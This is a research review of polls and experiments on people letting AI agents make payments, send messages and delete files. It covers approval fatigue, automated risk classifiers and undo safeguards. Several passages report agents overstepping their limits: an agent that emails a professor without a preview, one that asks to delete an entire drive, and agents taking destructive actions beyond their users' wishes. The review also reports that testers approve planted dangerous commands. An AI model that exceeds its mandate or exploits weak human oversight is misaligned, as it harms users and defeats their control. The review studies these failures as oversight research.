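SEON's question gives the agent the least discretion, because the person has already asked for the purchase. Half of respondents were still uncomfortable, perhaps because the question mentions credit card details. Only 15% said they would share financial information with an agent.

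In Accenture's report, Wright and colleagues describe the 32% as "ready to hand over purchase decisions", but these people would still check the agent's choice before paying. The report's most prominent figure is the 74% who would sooner rely on a personal AI agent than on their best friend to buy something for them. This is compatible with the 9% who would let the agent buy alone, because someone who would trust neither with a credit card can still prefer the agent.

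Visa's 38% is the highest figure for autonomous purchases in the table, but 60% of people in the same poll would not let an agent spend any amount without prior approval. Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers want AI help, not control* reports on a February 2026 Ipsos poll of 1,500 US adults, in which 27% of Gen Z respondents would let an agent both choose and buy a product without approval, compared with only 4% of Generation X and younger Boomers. Answers also varied by age in SEON's poll, but there Gen Z respondents were more likely to be uncomfortable (47%) than Millennials (34%), though less likely than Boomers (65%).

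Figures can also look high because they leave out the people most likely to refuse. TechRepublic's *Black Friday Sees Surge in AI-Assisted Shopping in UK* reports that 85% of those who already planned to use AI for their holiday shopping would trust it to place orders and pay automatically. That group was 22% of the adults surveyed, so the 85% amounts to about 19% of all of them.

### Paying bills and sending money to people

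Fewer polls ask about bills. GoCardless, which collects recurring payments for businesses, surveyed 300 UK consumers in February 2026 and published the results in *64% of people are open to agentic payments* (2026). The 64% combines the 12% who were very comfortable with AI managing their recurring payments and the 52% who would be comfortable on certain conditions, most commonly that they approve every payment.

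People were less willing to let an agent create a new commitment. About 29% would let it approve one-off bills, and between 26% and 29% would let it pause, reschedule or cancel existing payments. Only 16% would let it set up a new payment mandate, which allows a company to keep taking money from an account, and 14% would let it switch providers.

None of these polls reports how people feel about an agent sending money to another person. The transfers in the Consumer Reports and FCA polls stay within the customer's own accounts, and the payments in GoCardless's poll go to businesses. A father who would let an agent top up his current account from his savings might not let it send the same sum to his daughter. He could be afraid of paying the wrong person, or feel that he should make the gift himself. The polls don't show how common either reason is.

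### Spending limits and familiar companies

People are more willing to let an agent spend small sums than large ones. In Signicat's study, 19% would trust AI with low-value purchases and 8% with high-value ones. GoCardless found that 57% would allow payments of up to £100 without being asked. *Agentic commerce and consumer trust*, by Ecommpay, another payment company, reports that 44.3% of European consumers would let an agent spend up to £100 or €100, and 21.3% would not let it spend anything.

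These results probably overstate the effect of a limit, because offering people a list of amounts encourages them to choose one. In GoCardless's poll, about two thirds accepted some spending without approval, but 39% refused every action on the list, so at least one person in twenty gave contradictory answers. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* describes an April 2026 survey in the US, UK and Canada that asked about comfort instead, and three quarters of respondents were uncomfortable with an agent paying autonomously even if they could set spending limits and rules in advance. None of these polls reports asking randomly assigned groups the same question with and without a limit, which would measure the limit's effect directly.

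Visa reports that its own name greatly increases trust. Forestell writes that trust rises from 23% to 61% when Visa secures the transaction. But the 23% is trust in generative AI to handle payments, while the 61% is trust in Visa to manage them. Part of the difference is that people trust an established card company more than they trust software. A different group of about 1,030 people rated each brand, which is a reasonable sample, but the comparison does not show how adding Visa's name to a particular agent would affect trust.

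A familiar name is much less popular when people choose from a list of safeguards. Only 22% of PYMNTS Intelligence's respondents wanted certification by a trusted network or brand, the least popular of eleven conditions, although a Visa subsidiary commissioned the survey. In the FCA's poll, 13% said that an offer from a financial company they already trusted would make them more likely to use AI for their money, compared with 32% for clear rules protecting them. People still prefer some providers to others. Half of GoCardless's respondents ranked their own bank first for offering agent payments safely, and on average AI assistant brands ranked below the answer "I wouldn't trust anyone with this yet".

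### People who already let agents pay

EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* reports the highest figures for actual use. In a 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 markets, 10% said they had used AI agents to buy products in the previous six months. Another 11% had let AI refill shopping carts and make purchases automatically, and 11% had let it manage their finances and do banking tasks.

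Consumer Reports found almost no such use in the United States a few months earlier. It asked people whether they had used a financial service in which AI made decisions or acted for them without following fixed rules they had set. Only 1% said yes, and most of those described ordinary automation such as overdraft protection and scheduled transfers. Another 29% were unsure. Some of EY's respondents probably made the same mistake, since a grocery subscription without AI also refills a cart automatically. EY's survey also covers countries such as India and China, where people use AI more, so its higher figure may partly reflect a real difference.

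The FCA's figures are closer to the American ones. Of the 769 respondents who used AI for personal finance, 14% gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. They make up about 2% of the whole sample, and some of them will have given the AI access without the power to pay. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an International Monetary Fund note, also describes adoption as at an early stage. Forestell wrote in September 2026 that the vast majority of agent shopping services still kept a human involved. So probably no more than a few percent of people in the US and the UK had let an agent pay unasked when these polls took place.

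### After a costly mistake

Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* describes a survey of 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, sponsored by the identity-verification company Sumsub. If an agent made a costly error, such as booking a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date, 14% said they would stop using it, 55% would limit it to non-financial tasks, and 31% would continue to use it for everything and treat the mistake as their own.

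In Blackbox's survey, 69% would no longer let an agent handle their money after mistakes, so Blackbox's conclusion that trust in agents can survive mistakes does not hold for money. A British poll found a similar result. *UK consumers wary of AI shopping agents & payments* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 60% would stop using an AI shopping agent after a single mistake, according to a YouGov poll for the payment company ACI Worldwide.

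Both results are people's predictions of how they would react to an imagined error, and people who have come to rely on an agent may be more forgiving. The Blackbox sample was also favourable to agents, with only 24 people classed as sceptics. Respondents had three answers to choose from, and none was to keep using the agent for payments but approve each one. Some of the 55% might have chosen that, since 47% of respondents said elsewhere that they wanted to approve every financial transaction.

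### Error, fraud, loyalty and refunds

People may refuse because they expect the agent to make mistakes, fear fraud, doubt that it would serve their interests, or think they might not get their money back. Asking people how worried they are hardly shows which of these reasons matters most. In the FCA's poll, 62% were highly concerned about costly mistakes, 62% about fraud, 63% about recommendations that benefit companies and 67% about being left unprotected if something went wrong. Many may simply distrust AI with money in general, since the average respondent was highly concerned about more than eight of the twelve risks listed.

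The three versions of each service provide a better test. Yonder asked whether each version would make mistakes and fraud more or less likely. For advice alone, people who expected fewer mistakes outnumbered those who expected more by 20 percentage points. That lead fell to 6 points when the AI acted with approval, and when it acted without approval, those expecting more mistakes led by 13 points. People who expected more fraud led for all three versions, by 6 points for advice alone, 10 with approval and 19 without it. An approval step therefore seems to reassure people more about mistakes than about fraud.

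How much people fear fraud relative to mistakes also varies with the task. Yonder estimated how closely willingness to use each service was related to eight expected effects, including saving time and reducing stress. Reducing fraud ranked third for moving money between accounts but last for saving and investing, where avoiding mistakes mattered more. The differences were modest, and the analysis left out divided loyalty and refunds, so it can't show whether error and fraud matter more than those.

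There is less evidence on how much an agent's loyalty matters to people. Accenture's own analysis found that perceived impartiality becomes a key requirement when people consider letting an agent buy autonomously. This makes sense, because someone who approves each purchase can reject a product the agent favours for the seller's benefit. But none of the polls compares an agent working for a shop with an otherwise identical agent working only for its user.

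People appear to value reimbursement about as much as control. When Consumer Reports asked what would make people more comfortable with agents making financial decisions, the most popular answer, at 47%, was being able to reach a human who could stop the agent. Approving each action was chosen by 45%, full reimbursement for the agent's mistakes by 44% and an easy way to undo its actions by 43%. Some people who already use AI for financial matters may overestimate their protection. In the FCA's poll, 41% of them wrongly believed they would have a formal route to complain if investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot went wrong, compared with 21% of all respondents.

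About a quarter of people reject every safeguard on offer. The share who said that nothing would reassure or persuade them was 25% in Consumer Reports' poll, 24% in the FCA's and 23% in SEON's. PYMNTS Intelligence found 26% across its three countries, from 9% in the United Arab Emirates to 31% in the United States. The similar results from sponsors with different interests suggest that this group is real, at least in the US and the UK. Some of its members may see no use for an agent, and so have little reason to care how safe it is, rather than object on principle. In the FCA's poll, 42% of respondents said that one of their main reasons for not using AI was that they could manage their finances without outside help.

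## Will people let an agent send messages in their name?

Many people would let an agent write their messages, but fewer seem willing to let it send messages they haven't checked. There is less evidence on this than on payments, and the most direct study of sending had only 20 participants. Recipients often think less of a sender who had AI write a personal message.

### An email sent without a preview

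In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can search files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. They worked with invented documents and a test email account, so no emails went to real professors.

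In the second task, the agent wrote an email asking a professor for clarification and sent it without showing it to the student. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven measures. The table shows the average ratings for three of these measures and how the researchers classified the tasks.

| Task | Stakes | Reversible? | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
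|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted the agent to ask first significantly more for the email than for any other task. They also trusted it significantly less with the email than with any other task except planning the schedule. They did not report a significantly greater need to supervise the agent or check its work afterwards. This suggests they specifically wanted a say before the email went out, although a study of 20 people can easily miss moderate differences.

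All 20 participants called the missing confirmation the riskiest part of the email task, and 18 wanted a preview. Nobody rejected the agent altogether. Nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. Most agreed that they would use such an agent with the right safeguards (4.45 out of 5).

### Delegation regret

Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for this reaction, in which a user regrets that an agent acted without authorisation even though the work was good. One student thought it risky to have the agent send an unchecked email but added that "it did a good job with the information provided". In a milder case, eight students were surprised to find that the agent had saved a schedule as a file as well as displaying it during the scheduling task.

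The researchers distinguish delegation regret from two older problems with automation. People lose trust when a machine makes a mistake, and they get confused when it does something correct but unexpected, as airline pilots have with their cockpit systems. More accurate output would help with the first problem and clearer explanations with the second. To avoid delegation regret, people need a chance to say no before the agent acts.

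The email fits this definition only partly. Its average success rating of 3.70 was the lowest of the five tasks, so some students must have given it 3 or less. They may have objected partly because they disliked the result.

It is also unclear whether the agent exceeded its instructions. The assignment was to have the agent draft and send an email, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it once it was written. That student still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review the text.

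The same student explained that there might have been some context to add or leave out. This doubt is about whether the agent knew enough, so an agent that knew its user better might remove it. Another student found it "scary" that the agent sent emails and changed files "without my permission", which sounds more like an objection in principle. Delegation regret can therefore lead to a refusal based on either performance or principle.

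Pochampally and colleagues expect other people to react at least as strongly, since computer science students are comfortable with technology and these students knew the email account was a test. That is plausible, but the students were also using the agent for the first time. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without manual approval more often than new users do, and people may relax about email in the same way. The researchers call for longer studies of whether the regret fades.

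### Irreversible, visible or simply sent?

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the students reacted to whether a task was both irreversible and visible to other people, and not to high stakes alone. Their main evidence is that the file check scored much like the low-stakes tasks, even though submitting the wrong version of an assignment could harm a student more than sending an awkward email.

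This comparison supports the point about stakes but shows little about irreversibility, because the researchers classified both tasks as irreversible. In the file check, the agent only identified the right version and looked for missing materials, and the student could check its answer before taking the irreversible step of submitting. The students may have wanted the agent to ask before emailing mainly because the agent took the irreversible step itself only in that task.

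Other differences could also have contributed. The email was addressed to a professor, whose opinion matters to a student, and the agent did worse on it. Everyone completed the tasks in the same order. The researchers acknowledge that they can't identify the cause, and that the students were partly reacting to a version of OpenClaw that sends emails without first getting approval.

They propose an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility separately while keeping the stakes the same. For example, an agent could do one of four things with a student's project notes:

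| | Only the student sees the result | Someone else sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| **The student can undo it** | Save a second copy of the notes | Post them as a comment that the student can delete |
| **The student cannot undo it** | Overwrite the only copy | Email them to the professor |

If irreversibility is enough to cause the reaction, students should want to approve the overwriting about as much as the email. If visibility is enough, they should also want to approve the comment. The researchers would need to randomise the order of the tasks and ensure that the agent performed equally well on each. They could also show half of the students a preview to measure how much of the reaction an approval step removes.

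Even this design could not completely separate the two causes. A student who deletes a comment cannot make the professor forget having read it. An email program that delays delivery by a minute makes a message reversible only while nobody else can see it.

### Drafting and sending in the larger surveys

Communication drew the most requests for complete automation in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, at 25.3% of answers, which seems to contradict the students' reaction. The conflict largely disappears once one reads the five communication tasks:

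- drafting messages, emails or chat replies
- translating documents or conversations
- summarising meetings, calls or long text conversations
- coordinating with providers to schedule appointments
- communicating with customer service about a problem or an account

None of them describes sending a message to a friend, relative or colleague. A respondent who wanted AI to do all the drafting could still have expected to read the draft and press send. The 25.3% covers all five tasks together, so much of it may come from translation and summaries, which need not involve sending anything.

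Scheduling appointments and dealing with customer service require the agent to contact somebody, and many people seem comfortable with that. Respondents who wanted at least some automation of appointment scheduling asked the agent to carry out the task or act for them in 76.8% of their written descriptions. People may care less about how they come across to a dentist's receptionist than to a professor, and they can usually move an appointment if the agent gets it wrong.

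The ratings collected by Eriksson and colleagues show a similar pattern. Office help that includes drafting emails scored 5.88 out of 7 for acceptability, automatically improving one's style in all personal communications scored 5.21, and automatic replies to social invitations and messages scored 4.43. The gap between office help and automatic replies partly reflects the difference between work and friendship. Style improvement and automatic replies both concern personal messages, so the gap of about 0.8 points between them is a better guide to what people think of letting AI reply for them. But that gap still combines two changes, because the AI both decides what to say and sends the message.

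Eight percent of participants called the use dishonest for office help, 20% for improved style and 29% for automatic replies. An approval step would probably not satisfy all of these people, because even if the sender reads and approves an AI-written reply, the friend who receives it may still believe that the sender wrote it.

### How recipients judge AI-written messages

People tend to judge senders harshly for using AI when the message is meant to show that they care. *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports five experiments on this with 3,649 British participants. According to the University of Kent's article on the research, people who use AI for social tasks risk seeming to care less, while practical uses such as writing code or organising schedules attract far less criticism.

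Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, compared four kinds of message. They asked 280 people to imagine they had organised a neighbourhood event with a friend called John, who then texted them about how it went. Each person read one message, and about half saw a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of it. Participants then rated John's warmth, which covered traits such as kindness and trustworthiness, from 1 to 7.

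| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks the recipient for a success | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apologises for a failure | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Takes credit for a success | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blames the recipient for a failure | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label significantly reduced John's warmth when he gave thanks or apologised. The small increases for bragging and blaming could be due to chance.

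Khadpe and colleagues argue that the label makes a message weaker evidence of the sender's character, good or bad. To test this, they ran a separate study in which 119 people rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write John's message. Dividing the first rating by the sum of the two gives a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the message gives no evidence of whether John is warm. The apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. The blaming message rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, but the change was not statistically significant. The two studies therefore provide strong evidence that a label devalues an apology, and weaker evidence that it softens an accusation.

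Across all four kinds of unpleasant message, the AI label also lowered ratings of John's competence, from 4.70 to 4.09. When participants explained why he might have used AI, about half of their 145 reasons were that he needed help finding the right words. Only 9 implied that he had little regard for the recipient.

Condolences seem to follow the same pattern as thanks and apologies. Khadpe and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people judged the senders of condolences less warm if AI had helped. In an early public case, Vanderbilt University's administration apologised after many people were upset to learn that ChatGPT had written one of its letters. The Prindle Institute's *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing* points out that the letter's wording was not objectionable.

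The closest evidence on feedback at work comes from Zhu and Molnar's *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), in which 647 US adults each read one of four emails from someone called Alex: a close friend's thank-you note, an application to be a nanny, a cover letter for a job, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. Participants who learned that AI had generated the entire email rated Alex 1.69 standard deviations lower on traits such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence than those who learned that Alex had written it. That is a very large difference for an experiment of this kind, but it combines all four emails, so it does not show the effect for the colleague's feedback alone. Neither this experiment nor Khadpe and colleagues' included a manager, whose feedback may affect an employee's pay or promotion.

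How much the AI helps also matters. Zhu and Molnar cite a 2023 study by Glikson and Asscher in which people found AI-assisted apologies less sincere and were less forgiving. The effect was weaker when the sender had used AI only to translate the apology or correct its grammar.

### What recipients suspect

Recipients rarely react this way, because they seldom think about AI unless prompted. Zhu and Molnar told a third group nothing about how Alex had written the email. This group's impression of Alex averaged 0.43 on a standardised scale, practically the same as when people knew Alex had written it (0.39) and far above the average when they knew AI had written it (−0.94).

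A fourth group learned that Alex might have used AI, and their average impression was 0.13. Zhu and Molnar treat this as a mixture of the two certain cases, weighted by how likely people thought each one was:

0.13 = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94)

Here p is the probability that AI wrote the email. Solving the equation gives about 19%, so even people who had just been reminded that AI might have written it considered this unlikely. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. On average, they estimated that only 34% of their friends, relatives and close colleagues had ever done so.

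A sender who doesn't disclose using AI will therefore usually avoid the penalty, at least while people remain this unsuspecting. An agent that can reply without approval for each message may be harder to hide, because friends could become suspicious if every message gets an answer within seconds or if the sender later knows nothing about a conversation.

### When the agent itself shares private information

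In the experiments by Khadpe and colleagues and by Zhu and Molnar, AI wrote some or all of the message but a person sent it. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested sending more directly in *It's My Agent, Not Me*. Their 169 participants judged situations in which someone shares private information, such as telling a mutual friend about the participant's recent traumatic experience. In some versions the person shared it, and in others their AI agent did so automatically. Participants took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about.

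For each situation, participants marked nine versions of the message as acceptable or unacceptable. The versions combined three levels of detail with three levels of identifying information. People tolerated less identifying information when an agent shared it. But recipients were more willing to accept a detailed message about a third person from an agent than from a human, as long as it did not identify that person. All the situations already violated ordinary privacy norms, so the results may not apply to routine messages, such as confirming a lunch date.

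The experiment also shows a limit of approval steps. A preview lets the sender remove a friend's name before the message goes out, but the friend never sees the preview and has to rely on the sender's judgment.

### Do senders expect these reactions?

There is little direct evidence on whether senders foresee how recipients will judge them. Zhu and Molnar asked participants to imagine receiving a message, as did Khadpe and colleagues, but neither team asked senders to predict the reaction. Zhu and Molnar assume that senders know about the penalty and have a motive to hide their use of AI, but they did not test this. Many people use AI for messages, which is consistent with that assumption but also with senders having no idea that recipients might mind.

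In their comments on the email, the students who used OpenClaw worried mainly about the missing preview, not about what a professor might think of a student who lets software write to them. Researchers could test whether senders foresee recipients' reactions by asking them to predict how a recipient would rate them for an AI-written apology, with and without a label, and comparing the predictions with the actual ratings. If senders underestimate the penalty, some who now let an agent write their apologies might stop once they learned of it, however good the apologies were.

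## How do people guard against deletions, and do their checks work?

People who work with agents guard against deletions mainly by requiring agents to ask first, but they approve nearly every request and often miss the dangerous ones. Most of the evidence comes from software developers and experiments, because pollsters ask the public about money far more often than about deletion. *85% Reject an AI Boss* (Meyers, 2026) reviews many polls on what people would let AI do, none of which cover deleting files.

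The closest evidence is a July 2026 poll of readers of the newsletter Daily Tech Insider. Of those who answered, 72.8% wanted an agent on their work computer only to make suggestions, and 23.7% would give it access to selected folders and apps if it kept full logs. Respondents volunteered, so they don't represent the public, and they weren't told whether the agent could delete the folders' contents. Meyers also cites a survey with 1,053 responses from people who build AI systems. Among teams using agents, 65% let them write data only with a human involved, and 25% let them do so with full autonomy. Writing data can include overwriting it, but the question didn't distinguish deletion from harmless additions.

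### Deleting records through an assistant

Dizon and colleagues tested whether people keep deletions for themselves when an assistant is available. They expected students to use it freely for looking up or creating records and less often for changing or deleting them. The students worked in a content management system, software that stores a website's posts and user accounts. The researchers let half of the 50 students with an assistant choose between it and the ordinary pages and buttons, and told the other half to use it as much as possible. They counted these 50 students' chat turns in each task.

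| Operation | Number of tasks | Average chat turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 6 | 0.391 |
| Delete | 3 | 0.386 |
| Create | 4 | 0.354 |
| Update | 3 | 0.250 |

Students used the assistant about as much for deletions as for looking things up, and the differences between the four operations were not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Use may have been low for updates partly because the tasks came in a fixed order that began with an update, when some students may not have tried the assistant yet.

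Chat turns are also a rough measure of delegation. A student who checks that the assistant has found the right post before asking it to delete the post takes more turns than one who does it all in a single message, so caution can look like greater reliance. Dizon and colleagues call the result inconclusive for this reason. They still recommend building previews, confirmation steps and undo into the assistant, because designers can't assume that users will avoid risky requests.

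### How software practitioners decide

Software practitioners, who have more to lose, say they are much more careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 of them between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 69.2% were less likely to approve a request to delete files than other requests, and 23.4% would never allow it. Far more would never grant full administrator access (56.1%) or access to sensitive data (61.7%).

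More than 80% of respondents were more willing to grant a permission if it had clear limits or if the agent worked in an isolated environment, where it couldn't reach the rest of the computer. About two thirds were less willing if the request didn't fit the task.

One interviewee described an agent that had asked to delete the computer's entire C drive. When an agent asks to delete something, the interviewee asks why and, if there is a good reason, prefers to do it personally. The interviewee also relies on backups and on Git, which stores earlier versions of files, to recover from mistakes. A backup would not give someone who objected in principle to software deleting files a reason to allow it, so for many practitioners the refusal seems to depend on the agent's performance and on how much damage a mistake could do. The survey doesn't show whether this also holds for the 23.4% who would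 never allow deletion.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports similar caution in a larger survey. The company, which runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026. It found that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot and 60% block them from making unapproved system changes, which can include software installations and altered settings as well as deletions.

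The same survey found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier fell from 57% to 47%. People still restrict agents despite this rapid growth in use, but the company gives no earlier figures for autopilot or blocked changes, so it is unclear whether those restrictions are loosening.

Many people do not carefully read the requests they are asked to approve. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others. But only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading every request "defeats the point of being faster", because it means clicking something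 every ten seconds.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from having to approve many requests. The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

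The newsletter Resilient Cyber, in *The human in the loop illusion*, took the 93% approval rate as an admission that human approval does not work as a safeguard. The rate alone can't show this, because if 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, someone who reads each one closely will approve 97.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who notices. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

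The decline over the session is consistent with approval fatigue. However, more than four in five testers approved the command even early on, which suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have seen no reason to worry in a test environment that held none of their own work. People guarding their own files would probably do better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more attentive than usual.

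According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point either turned off approval requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval turned off. Experienced users approve fewer actions by hand but don't step in much more often while the agent works, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, so closer supervision replaces only some of the approvals they give up.

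People look more closely at some requests than others. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger, but either way they must have read at least part of it.

Workers also make few changes to what AI writes. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults about ten common work tasks. They used 66% of AI output with minor edits or none, but only 6% with none, so in most cases somebody had looked at the text closely enough to edit it. Light editing may also mean that the output was good. A colleague may still find a mistake in a report, but nobody can review a deleted file unless a copy exists.

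### Fewer requests in plain language

People reject more requests when they get only a few and can understand them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 US adults from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The user's instructions called for 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond them, including permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

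Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, they approved or denied every action. In the second, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven that nobody had asked for, to the participant. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. The table covers five of the seven unrequested actions and shows how often people approved each one when the agent asked.

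| Unrequested action | Approve every action | Model filters requests | User sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |

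People who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of the seven unrequested actions, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. They faced 18 requests in about eleven minutes, each described in ordinary words. More than a third of the requests were unwanted, which gave participants more reason to stay alert. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these features helped most. Some approvals of unrequested actions may not have been mistakes, since some people may have been happy to delete an old timesheet.

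Setting rules first gave weaker protection than reviewing each action. Of the 35 people who set rules, 29 chose "ask" for deletions, which postponed the decision, and 17 of those 29 then approved deleting the timesheet. The 59% in the table exaggerates the difference between the designs, because people strict enough to choose "never" did not see the request. Of all 35, at least 49% ended up with a deleted timesheet, compared with 35% of those who reviewed each action, a gap that could be due to chance in groups this small. The difference across all seven actions is more reliable, with people who set rules blocking a share about 20 percentage points lower than people who reviewed each action.

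Yan could not determine why the people who had written the rules approved more. They may have assumed that, with their rules in place, anything reaching them was probably acceptable. They felt as much in control as the other groups, so feeling in control is a poor guide to whether a safeguard works.

Choosing "never" would have protected the timesheet, but it would also have blocked a deletion that the user's instructions required. People may choose "ask" because a rule for all deletions is too broad. Yan suggests letting the system use several past decisions to propose narrower rules for the user to confirm. For deletions, such a rule might cover temporary files but not documents.

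### Permanent permissions and mistakes

Research on data sharing suggests that people also readily give lasting permissions. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 200 US adults to imagine training a personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, such as booking travel or managing taxes, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular pieces of information. They could answer yes or no, either permanently or just for that occasion.

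The paper reports that 95.1% of people chose "always share" at least once. It uses a lower figure, 82.8%, to compare how people responded when the assistant asked for the right information and when it made mistakes. In the five scenarios where the assistant requested information it did not need, 74.4% chose "always share" at least once.

This fall may be partly because only five of the 20 scenarios were flawed, which gave people fewer chances to choose "always share". But they also had fewer chances to choose "never share", and the proportion who chose it at least once still rose from 68.0% to 78.8%. This rise is better evidence that many people noticed the unnecessary requests and became stricter.

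People mainly struggled to notice when the assistant didn't need a piece of information. When they wrongly believed it did, they agreed to share the information 78% of the time. Someone who wrongly believes that a folder contains only temporary files might approve its deletion just as readily, though sharing data and losing it are different harms.

Wu and colleagues also built a system that predicts a person's decisions from their earlier ones and from those of similar people. Its predictions were correct 85.1% of the time. But a system that learned from everyday approvals could misjudge what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or facing a deadline, so clicking "allow" many times does not mean that they want the same thing done automatically in future.

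### Agents that ask only when they detect a risk

An agent could also interrupt its user only when something looks risky. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, tested this with messages. Their 450 US participants supplied real personal information, and an agent then spoke for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. The information included things they did not want the others in the chat to know. The agent asked for approval before every message, only when a separate AI model detected sensitive information, or never.

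Among people whose agent asked only about risky messages, 68% correctly identified leaks of private information, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who approved none. With about 150 people in each group, a gap of six points could easily be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that the first group did not do noticeably worse than people who approved every message. The first group also felt more in control than those people did.

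The method depends on the detector. It raised only three false alarms in 2,250 messages, but it missed 61 of the messages that contained sensitive information, or about 16%. An agent working alone would have sent those without asking.

Claude Code now uses a similar approach for commands. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of its paid plans run by default in "auto mode", in which an AI model checks risky types of actions and blocks those that seem destructive or irreversible. In the test with planted commands, this check stopped 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The human testers stopped only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943.

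Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have matched it to the work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets customers leave its agent running longer.

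The automated check did slightly worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. Deletion requests are especially prone to this error because it is easy to detect that a command deletes something but often hard to tell whether the user wanted that particular thing deleted. A programmer who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on her own computer, while the agent prepares to delete the shared ones as well. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems that customers rely on.

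### Undo, backups and narrow permissions

Approval steps and automated checks are meant to stop a wrong deletion before it happens. Backups and undo reduce the harm from deletions that get through. They don't require anyone to recognise the mistake in advance, which Anthropic's testers usually failed to do.

In auto mode, Claude Code edits files inside a project without a separate check, because version control lets the user review the edits later. But Git can restore only what the user has saved to it, so auto mode looks up what the user would lose before running a command that could discard unsaved work. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes showing people similar information, so that a deletion request would state whether and how they could get the files back.

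Delaying a deletion gives people time to change their minds. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo the action afterwards. For a longer delay, the agent could move files to a holding folder that empties after 30 days. Either way, someone has to notice the mistake before the time runs out. A countdown of a few seconds may be of little use to someone who leaves the agent running overnight, and a month may be too short for tax records the owner opens once a year.

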